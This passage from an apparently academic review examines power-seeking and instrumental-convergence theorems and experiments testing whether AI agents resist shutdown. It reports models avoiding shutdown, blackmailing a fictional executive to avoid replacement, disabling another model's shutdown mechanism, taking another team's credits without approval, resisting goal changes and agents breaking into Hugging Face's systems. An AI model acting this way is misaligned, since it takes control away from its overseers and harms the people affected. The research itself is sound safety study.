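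### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition can give even a weakly convergent ranking of all branches if his three conditions are all we know about the distribution of goals.

His proof uses two branches that offer different kinds of control. With three ports, the first branch lets the captain rule out a port and gives her an even chance of the other two. The second branch lets her raise the chance of one port to 60 percent and leaves 20 percent for each of the others.

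| Captain's goal | Value of ruling out a port | Value of favoring a port |
|---|---|---|
| Two ports are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One port is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A captain who is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad port, while one who is hard to please wants the best chance of reaching the one good port. A symmetric distribution can consist almost entirely of either kind of goal, so symmetry alone is not enough to predict which branch a captain is more likely to choose.

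For this pair, ruling out a port is better exactly when the middle port's value is more than a third of the way from the worst value to the best. If the three values are independent draws from a uniform distribution, this is true for two thirds of goals. Symmetry makes each port equally likely to have the middle value, but it doesn't determine where that value tends to fall between the other two.

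Tarsney considers a natural numerical measure of power: the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. Ruling out a port scores higher (about 0.69) than favoring one (0.65), although nearly every agent that is hard to please would choose to favor one.

The same problem can arise without any later choices. Suppose the captain can go to Lisbon for certain or toss a coin between Cork and Bergen. She prefers Lisbon for two thirds of the possible goals if exactly one port is bad, but the coin toss for two thirds if exactly one is good. Under Gallow's assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either option, because each goal that most ports satisfy has an equally likely mirror image that few ports satisfy. Tarsney's assumptions allow one of these kinds of goal to be much more common than the other.

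To predict which branch an agent will choose in such cases, we therefore need to know something about how it got its goal. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores the goal's origin will either leave some choices unranked or fail to predict behavior.

### Absolute and near-absolute power

The incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome on the list with certainty. Absolute power includes every possible lottery, so it ranks above every lesser position by inclusion, and an agent that has it always gets its favorite outcome.

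Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive as absolute power, since small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility. He also says that the probability of choosing such power changes smoothly, but this can fail when many goals are close to indifferent. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can either keep one of them for certain or take control. With 99 percent control, it gets the outcome it chooses 99 percent of the time, and the other nine share the remaining 1 percent equally. Alternatively, it might have to bid for full control with only a 10 percent chance of success. If the bid fails, its opponents bring about the outcome it likes least.

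| How the agent values the ten outcomes | Takes full control | Takes 99 percent control | Makes the 10 percent bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is good, the rest equally bad | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Independent values, uniform distribution | 95% | about 90% | 18% |
| One is bad, the rest equally good | 55% | 10% | 10% |

Distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can come as close as we like to the first and last rows. In the last row, taking 99 percent control instead of keeping a good outcome would leave the agent worse off by only about a thousandth of the difference between its worst and best outcomes. But the agent has nothing to gain from taking control, so it usually doesn't.

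The bid follows a simple rule. Let *s* be the value of the outcome the agent already has. It makes the bid when the chance of success is greater than

(s − worst) / (best − worst).

This makes precise a condition that Tarsney states informally. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. His assumptions about random goals don't determine how often either exception applies. He leaves open how likely agents are to seek power when doing so is risky and has significant downsides. Future research on that question would need well-supported assumptions about both the goals and the risks.

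### How realistic is the condition?

Tarsney doubts that anyone could have absolute power. How close an agent can come depends partly on how finely the outcomes are divided. Any captain with enough fuel has nearly absolute power if the only outcomes are three ports, but nobody has it if the outcomes distinguish between the positions of every ship at sea.

Whether seeking power is worthwhile also depends on other agents. Tarsney distinguishes a system that has superhuman abilities and a good chance of taking control from AI systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything. In such a world, seeking power is risky and can rule out other attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do.

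Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider both possibilities in their replies to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. They doubt that people could deter far more powerful AI systems, since countries deter one another partly because their strength is comparable. They also describe a simple model in which many AI systems, some with goals that suit humanity and some without, divide resources by bargaining. No single system takes everything in this model, but people could fare much worse if the systems fought. They find it hard to say whether one dominant system or many would be safer. That leaves open whether any system would have the opportunity that Tarsney's argument requires.

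A person can have absolute power without taking power from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would defer to anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can then be sure of getting their way only if the others can't stop them. Tarsney doesn't prove when gaining power requires taking it from others.

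Little has been published about his paper. In August 2025, Tarsney (2025) listed it on his CV as under review. Thorstad doesn't discuss it in his 2026 paper on power-seeking theorems. His objection to counting permutations still applies, because Tarsney's symmetry condition also treats every rearrangement of a goal as equally likely. Tarsney accepts that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

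Cappelen and colleagues mention the paper only briefly, as recent work on an open question. They suggest strengthening the case for convergence by assuming more about the environment, which is the opposite of Tarsney's approach. If people constantly replaced AI systems, took the products of their work and frustrated their goals, those systems would have more reason to seek power. Such treatment lowers *s* in the rule for risky bids, so a smaller chance of success is enough to justify a bid.

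### What happens when outcomes record the act

Tarsney's trees can be small worlds in Gallow's sense, because the same outcome can appear on several branches. The captain can reach Lisbon whether she signs the contract or declines it, and her goal gives Lisbon the same value either way. Inclusion depends on this overlap, because if every outcome specified whether she signed, no lottery available after signing would also be available after declining.

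Interiority and its permuted version also fail, because a branch has an interior only if it can give every outcome on the list a positive probability. Adding a fourth port to the list removes their ranking if the captain can't reach that port on either branch.

Only permuted inclusion can compare branches that share no outcomes. Tarsney proves only weak convergence for it, but a small addition to his argument gives strict convergence in this case. Suppose X offers a relabeled copy of Y and at least one more lottery. Under some goals, the extra lottery is better than everything in the copy. Because X and Y share no outcomes, Y's best lottery can be better than everything in the copy but worse than the extra lottery. The extra lottery then makes X better than Y, so X is more likely to be the better branch overall. This couldn't happen in Tarsney's counterexample because both branches led to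 the same ports.

If the distribution is symmetric over the longer list of outcomes, recording the act therefore weakens convergence but doesn't remove it. When the contract limits the captain to two ports, her chance of declining falls from 67 to 60 percent, because three of the five outcomes now follow from declining. When the contract lets the owner draw lots, and the values are independent samples from the same bell curve, her chance falls from 100 to about 66 percent.

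These results still require an exact copy. Suppose the contract sends her to Lisbon for certain, while declining lets her choose any port but adds a 1 percent chance of shipwreck. None of the four definitions ranks these branches, because declining no longer offers her any outcome for certain.

Tarsney treats preferences about acts as an open question. He expects them to rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might strongly dislike seeking power. But he thinks an agent we know nothing about is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so weaker forms of convergence might survive. The calculations above support him if symmetry holds on the longer list.

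That is a strong condition. A captain who hates breaking with her owner would probably dislike having declined, whichever port she reached, so the values of all three outcomes would fall together. Under symmetry on the longer list, those three values are no more closely connected than any others. If we instead add one shared value for declining, which is as likely to be positive as negative and usually large compared with the differences between ports, she declines only slightly more than half the time.

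Absolute power is impossible if outcomes include how the agent gained power, because an agent that has taken control can't also bring about an outcome in which it never took control. An agent with symmetrically drawn preferences may still be more likely to take control if that leads to more outcomes, but a strong general preference for or against doing so would matter more than the number of outcomes.

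## From perfect planners to trained agents

The theorems of Turner and colleagues, Gallow, and Tarsney assume a single, well-informed agent that always finds its best plan. They cover either goals drawn at random or counts of a goal's permutations. A trained system may fit none of these assumptions, since it makes mistakes, sees only part of its situation, shares the world with other agents, and has whatever goals its training produced. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

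### Decision rules that people can retarget

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimal choice. It considers any decision rule that takes a setting, such as a utility function or another adjustable part of the procedure, and returns the probability of each outcome. A rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation turns every setting that makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B into one that makes it more likely to choose from B.

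Sometimes *n* different permutations do this. If they always lead to different settings, and the rule could have had each of those settings, then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favor B as settings that favor A.

In their simplest example, a game of *Pac-Man* can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which allows six possible goals. The ghost has the highest value in two of them. In each of those two, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's makes the player choose that fruit instead. The four resulting goals are all different, so goals that favor fruit outnumber goals that favor the ghost by four to two.

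Working through the same six goals for other decision rules shows how little the result depends on choosing well.

| How the player chooses | Goals that make the ghost likelier | Goals that make fruit likelier | Ties | Average chance of the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 2 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| Lowest value | 2 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| Highest value, with occasional mistakes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
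| At random among values of 3 or more | 0 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| At random | 0 | 6 | 0 | 33% |
| Always the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All of these rules are retargetable except the one that always picks the ghost, because changing the goal doesn't change its choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that decision-making based on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. A rule can also be retargetable without having a goal. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1.

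The last column explains the pattern. A rule that responds only to values, not to which outcome has them, gives every outcome the same average chance over an orbit. Ending with the ghost is usually less likely than ending with a fruit because there are two fruits and only one ghost. The theorem therefore extends the earlier results to agents that aren't perfectly rational, but the results still depend just as much on how the modeler lists outcomes. If there were three ghosts, and the game recorded which one caught the player, the average chance of ending with a ghost would be three in five.

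The same reasoning covers an agent that thinks of a few plans and picks the best, provided it is equally likely to think of each plan. A more realistic agent finds easy plans first. Suppose a robot can switch off or do one of ten jobs, and its goal assigns each of the eleven outcomes a value drawn independently from the same distribution. Staying on is best for ten in eleven of its possible goals. But if the robot can work out how to do only one of the jobs, it stays on for half of its possible goals.

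Turner and Tadepalli also discuss procedures that approach the best choice as they run longer. They expect such a procedure to show the same tendencies after a finite time, under mild conditions, but they have not proved it.

### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. At the start, the player can jump or move up, down, left or right.

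Suppose the player will die unless its first move is down a ladder. If its decision rule is retargetable over first moves, it will usually choose one of the other four moves and die. If the rule is retargetable over what happens later, the player will usually go down the ladder, because most possible later outcomes require it to be alive. Whether the player tends to survive therefore depends on whether we permute the values of actions or of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful for getting the agent to do a job.

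They then ask whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room, because the player can collect more items and reach more places. An agent that chooses the final screen with the highest value therefore leaves the room under most permutations of the screens' values.

Nobody trains agents on a separate value for every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that adds up fixed amounts for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and they permute those four amounts. A designer can easily make a sword worth more than a key, so this avoids a problem Turner had raised about his earlier work, that a permuted goal might be one nobody could specify.

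The result now depends on how well the algorithm explores. The deep Q-network, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth, so no permutation of their values can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can also explore three rooms to the right, where there is a sword. They argue that this agent stays in the first room only if a key is worth more than a sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave.

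The swap is hardly necessary for the listed inventories, because an agent that explores the extra rooms can finish with both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone whenever both items have positive value. The agent leaves because the designer has made items worth collecting, which is a substantial assumption about the agent's goal.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since people want algorithms they can direct to many different tasks. They speculate that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, and that most settings of the reward would produce an agent that seeks power. But in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training on a reward does not necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize it. The theorem concerns how a training process responds to changes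 in the reward, so it doesn't require the agent to try to maximize reward. Applying it to a real training process still takes evidence that permuting the rewards would change the agent's behavior in the way the theorem requires.

### Agents that know only part of their situation

Most of the earlier theorems assume that the agent can observe which state it is in. Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem that doesn't require this, but they don't see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

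An agent that can't tell its options apart benefits less from having them. Suppose a robot can switch off, clean a floor or stock some shelves, and each plan is certain to succeed. If the three values are independent draws from the same bell curve, staying on is best for two thirds of goals. Now suppose the two jobs are behind unmarked doors, and each door is equally likely to lead to either job. Going through a door is then better than switching off for only half of the robot's possible goals. If the doors have signs that are right 80 percent of the time, the figure is about 61 percent.

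*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a result about agents that can pursue many goals to agents that only partly observe the underlying state. The result is about what such agents must know about their environment. This is relevant to predictions that depend on how an agent represents its future, but it doesn't imply that the agent will seek power or try to avoid being shut down.

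Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains and criticizes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that is closer to the subject. Thornley considers an agent that is uncertain what will happen and can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. He proves that the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

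For example, suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. The button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 percent if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. The expected utilities are 7, 9.4 and 4.6 respectively, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button, which makes this a small-world decision in Gallow's sense. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent if somebody had just asked it to shut down. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

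Thorstad also points out that a request gives the agent information. In the example, suppose the request convinces the agent that carrying on has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −20. Carrying on is now worth −2 on average, so shutting down is better and the agent will try to get the button pressed. This answer works only if the agent wants to avoid the disaster and trusts the person who made the request. Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for people would not respond this way, but says that anyone who expects such an agent must argue for that separately.

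### Two agents in a maze

Turner and colleagues originally defined POWER, their measure of how well an agent could achieve goals in general, for a single agent. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) calculated a version for two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, that move around a maze of 31 cells. The human agent first learns alone, finding the best policy for each of its possible goals. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies and let the AI agent learn its best response to each one. An agent's POWER in a state is its average future reward over many pairs of goals, adjusted as in the original measure.

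Although the two agents' goals were statistically independent, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo measured this by correlating the agents' POWER across all combinations of positions.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

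Blocking weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other. It strengthened the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9.

These results support Turner's expectation that agents with unrelated goals may come into conflict, without assuming that one agent's gain is always the other's loss. But the design makes conflict easier to produce. Each agent's goal assigns a separate random value to every combination of positions, so the value of an agent's position depends on where the other one stands. The human agent also can't change its policies after the AI agent arrives. And an agent would not necessarily choose a position with high POWER when pursuing its actual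 goal, so the correlations don't measure how often the AI agent would trap the human one.

### Why permuted goals may not matter

Each of these extensions still averages over goals or counts their permutations. Thorstad argues that facts about permutations are "motivationally inert". Suppose a patient agent in Turner and colleagues' eight-state world values being off at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, and two states in the right room at 1 each. It switches itself off. If we swapped the values of being off and one of the right-hand states, the agent would go right. But the agent acts on the values it has, and the permuted goal gives it no reason to do anything else.

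The permutations might instead represent what the agent could easily have wanted. Thorstad responds with his street-crossing example, in which he could not easily have preferred robbing the old lady to helping her, however many other crimes were open to him. He thinks a superintelligent agent could likewise reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity, even if its training and its ability to learn values were imperfect.

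Thorstad is right that permutations are irrelevant to an agent whose goal we know. But the theorems are meant for agents whose goals we don't know, and for those agents, counting goals is useful if the permuted goals are about equally likely. How likely each goal is depends on how the agent got its goal, so a reply to Thorstad needs a model of training.

### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) models trained agents by assuming that training gives an agent a goal, represented by a reward function that may differ from the reward its designers used. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent takes the best action according to that goal in every state it visited during training.

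Their example is the video game *CoinRun*. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves exactly like one whose goal is to reach the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a state it has never visited, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects only once. Other actions let it reach some *recurrent* states, to which it can return again and again. Their theorem has several assumptions:

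- The agent's goal is equally likely to be any training-compatible goal.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future that the discounted number of visits it can make to at least one recurrent state is more than 1.
- It can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, and the agent can enter a garage at the next step and stay there. The garage is then worth ten times its reward, because the agent receives that reward at every step, while shutting down gives its reward only once. If the reward is 6 for shutting down and 0.5 for the garage, shutting down is better, with a value of 6 against 5. If we swap the two rewards, the garage is better, with a value of 60 against 0.5.

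Every goal that favors shutting down has a partner of this kind for each recurrent state that meets the condition. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that with *n* such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals, which is three quarters for three states and ten elevenths for ten. As the agent becomes more patient, more states meet the condition.

The assumption that rewards are not negative matters a great deal. If every available reward lies between −4 and −1, staying in the garage gives a total reward of at most −10, while shutting down gives at least −4. Shutting down is then best no matter how we permute the rewards.

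The theorem also still assumes that the agent chooses optimally for the goal it has learned, but changes which goals the agent might have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is therefore not quite accurate in describing the theorem as replacing the idealization of optimality with one about compatibility with training.

### Are the compatible goals symmetric enough?

The proof requires every swapped goal to remain compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar reason that changing the rewards of unvisited states can't affect the rewards the agent received in training. That is true, but a goal is compatible only if it also makes the agent's actions better than the ones it didn't take, some of which could have led to unvisited states.

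A new example tests this step. A robot spends its training in a workshop. It could walk to a garage and stay there, but it never does. After training, somebody places it in a hallway, where it can enter the garage permanently or switch off, but can't return to the workshop. Its discount rate is 0.9, and its goal assigns rewards of 200, 15, 1 and 0, in some order, to the workshop, the garage, the hallway and being off.

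All the assumptions on Krakovna and Kramar's list can hold here. Only 12 of the 24 possible arrangements of the rewards are compatible with training, because the robot would have left the workshop if the garage had a higher reward. Switching off is best in eight of those 12. According to the theorem, the robot should avoid shutdown in at least half of them, but it does so in only a third. The proof fails because some swaps give the garage such a high reward that the robot would have gone there during training.

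The general tendency can hold even where the guarantee fails. The next table gives the share of training-compatible goals for which switching off is best, assuming the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It also shows the result if the robot collects the reward for being off at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model.

| When the robot collects the reward for being off | Garage out of reach in training | Garage within reach in training |
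|---|---|---|
| Once | 5% | 10% |
| At every later step | 50% | 67% |

Most of the tendency to avoid shutdown in this example arises because the reward for being off is counted only once. Training also has an effect, because a robot that could have gone to the garage and didn't probably values the garage less than we would otherwise expect, so it has less reason to stay on to go there.

The effect would reverse if the hallway led back to the workshop instead of the garage and the reward for being off counted at every step. Switching off would then be best for only a third of the compatible goals, because the robot chose the workshop throughout its training, which is evidence that it values being there. Krakovna and Kramar's last assumption excludes this case, but a deployed system can often keep doing the kind of work it did in training.

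The proof holds if we also assume that the agent could not have reached any of the relevant new states during training. This is reasonable for a game like *CoinRun*, where no action in a training level leads to a test level. It is less reasonable for a system that trains and works in the same connected environment.

### What an agent learns about new situations

Thorstad accepts the formal result for the sake of argument but rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. The number of options hardly affects the chance that the person will walk away, because what they have learned about theft and other snakes still applies. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations,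 so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

This is a strong objection to treating the reward of every unvisited state as unrelated to what the agent has learned, but it doesn't show that the agent will learn the right features. The *CoinRun* agent generalized consistently, but it learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to get the coin. An agent with either goal would have a reason to avoid shutting down if shutting down ended the game early. That reason would come from the particular goals that training made likely, so we could find it without counting permutations.

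Krakovna and Kramar's model therefore addresses part of Thorstad's objection. They link an agent's possible goals to its training, and show that good behavior in training may not determine how the agent behaves in a new situation. They don't show which of the goals consistent with that training an agent could easily have acquired. Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that their shutdown setting is common, or that the agent's behavior in it would lead to catastrophe. He agrees that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests, and that more could make them safer.

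Designers can also try to give an agent preferences that leave it no reason to prolong its operation. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid environments, where the agents could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had and for varying the length of their games, and they learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent will sometimes pass up a long game with many coins for a short game with few, which could make it much less useful.

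An agent that accepts shutdown in training might still resist it elsewhere. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies this risk by representing shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. It starts with an agent that doesn't resist entering those states and examines how fragile that behavior is.

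## What the behaviour of current AI agents can show

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney make claims about most of the goals an agent might have, so a test of those claims on real systems would have to vary the goal. If an AI agent resists shutdown in 900 of 1,000 attempts at one task, researchers have learned a lot about how it behaves on that task but have sampled only one goal.

### Varying the goal and keeping the options fixed

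A better test would keep the agent, its situation and its options the same and change only its goal. Suppose researchers give an agent 20 goals, run it 50 times with each, and find that it prevents its own shutdown in half of the 1,000 runs. If it did so every time for ten of the goals and never for the other ten, its choice clearly depends on its goal. If it did so half the time for every goal, either staying on is equally useful for all of them or the agent has a habit unrelated to usefulness. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers should include some goals that shutting down would serve, such as saving electricity.

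The researchers would also have to exclude other explanations. The agent may have misunderstood unclear instructions, or it may be imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Training may have rewarded it so often for finishing tasks that it persists even when persisting is pointless. It may not be pursuing the assigned goal at all. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B in small grid worlds. The agent could complete intermediate steps towards a goal, but goal-like features irrelevant to its task also influenced where it went.

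The best-known experiments have mostly varied the instructions, the incentives or the model's training instead of the final goal.

### Shutdown in the middle of a math quiz

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

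In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined whether unclear instructions could explain such results. They built a similar quiz and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version of the quiz | Episodes in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
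| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the quiz | 100% |

Anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early, so the 7 percent in the first row doesn't mean the model sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93 percent. In 89 percent of the failures in the second version, the model's written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes.

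Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the quiz gives little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. In the comments on their post, one reader replied that this missed the point, because a model that prevents its shutdown to finish a quiz is already reasoning in the way Omohundro and Bostrom described. The reader argued that clearer instructions only give the model a stronger reason to do something else. One of the researchers responded by distinguishing "narrow" convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from "general" convergence, in which training has made the model preserve itself whenever it can. The reader saw no need for a separate general kind, because the result is much the same if a model works out in each task that staying on is useful.

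The reader is right that instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting drive to survive. Gallow's Sia has no such drive either. But the quiz tests only one goal, so it can't show that the model would reason the same way about many others. The last row of the table comes closest to varying the goal, because the model has nothing left to finish. The model's compliance in that case fits the view that staying on was only a means, but it fits the DeepMind explanation equally well, because waiting until the end also removes the conflict between the instructions.

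That row also makes it harder to apply the theorems to these models. A randomly drawn goal usually gives an agent preferences about what happens after the quiz, and so some reason to keep running or to stop. But Gemini behaved as if its goal ended with its last answer.

### Protecting a model for no obvious purpose

In other experiments, models have resisted shutdown even though this served no obvious goal. A reader of the DeepMind post pointed to tests by the AI company Anthropic, in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Many still did so when they had no explicit goal and had read that the replacement would share their goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

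Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which, in 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of friendly interaction. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts did not emphasize completing the assigned task.

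Instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for these results. An agent that wants only to achieve its goal has little reason to fear a successor with the same goal, and saving another model seems to do nothing for the task. The models may have learned these responses from human writing about loyalty and survival. Agents can disable a shutdown mechanism for reasons other than achieving their goal, so counting how often they do it doesn't measure how often they do it as a means to that goal.

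### Making a shortcut more or less useful

Experiments can study means more directly by changing how useful they are. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down after its budget runs short. It can apply for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs.

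The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rates varied greatly between versions.

| Version of the tasks | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
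| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure can't succeed | 17.6% |

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to instrumental reasoning. The rules permit the shortcut in both, so the difference between them suggests that models take it partly because it helps. This is good evidence that they aren't just taking shortcuts out of habit. But the seven tasks differ in their options as well as their goals, and only some of the shortcuts involve anything on Bostrom's list. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that such evidence doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals.

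The last row fits better with a different claim, that most of the *plans* that would achieve some difficult goal are dangerous. Turner (2026) calls this "success-conditioned convergence" in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. When the official procedure can't succeed, a model has to break the rules or leave the task unfinished, and which it does depends on the model as well as the task. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and described this as protecting the service. GPT-5.5, with the same goal and options, reported the shortfall and stopped.

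The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, obtained a less clear result about usefulness. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) wanted to start making the convergence thesis testable. They varied twelve features of eleven simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent choosing means to an end. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

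The two groups of features predicted about equally well when models would do something their users had not approved. Giving a model an explicit goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's goals, nearly always raised the rate of unapproved actions when it had a clear effect. But it made little difference whether the unapproved action would work. This fits poorly with an explanation based on means and ends, since an agent has no instrumental reason to do something that can't succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they conveyed this feature more subtly than the others and don't know what the models believed about it. They also varied whether a model had a stated goal, but not which goal it had.

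They also describe a problem that affects much of this research. The behavior was so rare in their first simulations that they had to redesign the simulations to produce it. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehavior will probably become less common even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers stopped adjusting when the rate was unusually high. The team reduced this risk by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features, but rates from scenarios selected for misbehavior are still little evidence of how models behave across the "wide range of situations" in Bostrom's definition.

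AI agents tend to show low rates of power-seeking when the task doesn't call for extra power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer and looked for signs that they had taken more access or resources than their work required. Across 2,800 tasks, and after correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5 percent per model. The models showed more resistance to having their goals changed. Azarm and colleagues classify this separately from power-seeking, but keeping one's present goals is one of Bostrom's five convergent means, and the one for which Gallow finds some support. Low rates of power-seeking therefore don't show that the other behaviours predicted by the convergence thesis are also rare.

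### The same scenarios at different stages of training

If convergence depended only on an agent's situation, further training should have little effect once the agent was competent. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 test scenarios covering behavior such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted actions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to test 16 successive versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its training.

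After the model had learned from example answers, an AI judge found signs of instrumental reasoning in 25 percent of its responses. The figure rose to 38 percent after training on people's preferences. During the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, it peaked at 46 percent early on and fell to 12 percent by the end.

The scenarios stayed the same throughout, so these changes must come from the model or the measurement. The measurement may be unreliable, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of responses at the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, they may have run out of space before proposing anything. And the model could only describe what it would do, not do it. If the decline is real,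 though, training to achieve a goal doesn't steadily increase this kind of behavior, and a prediction based only on the agent's options would have missed both the rise and the fall.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what the agents did. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of individual agents.

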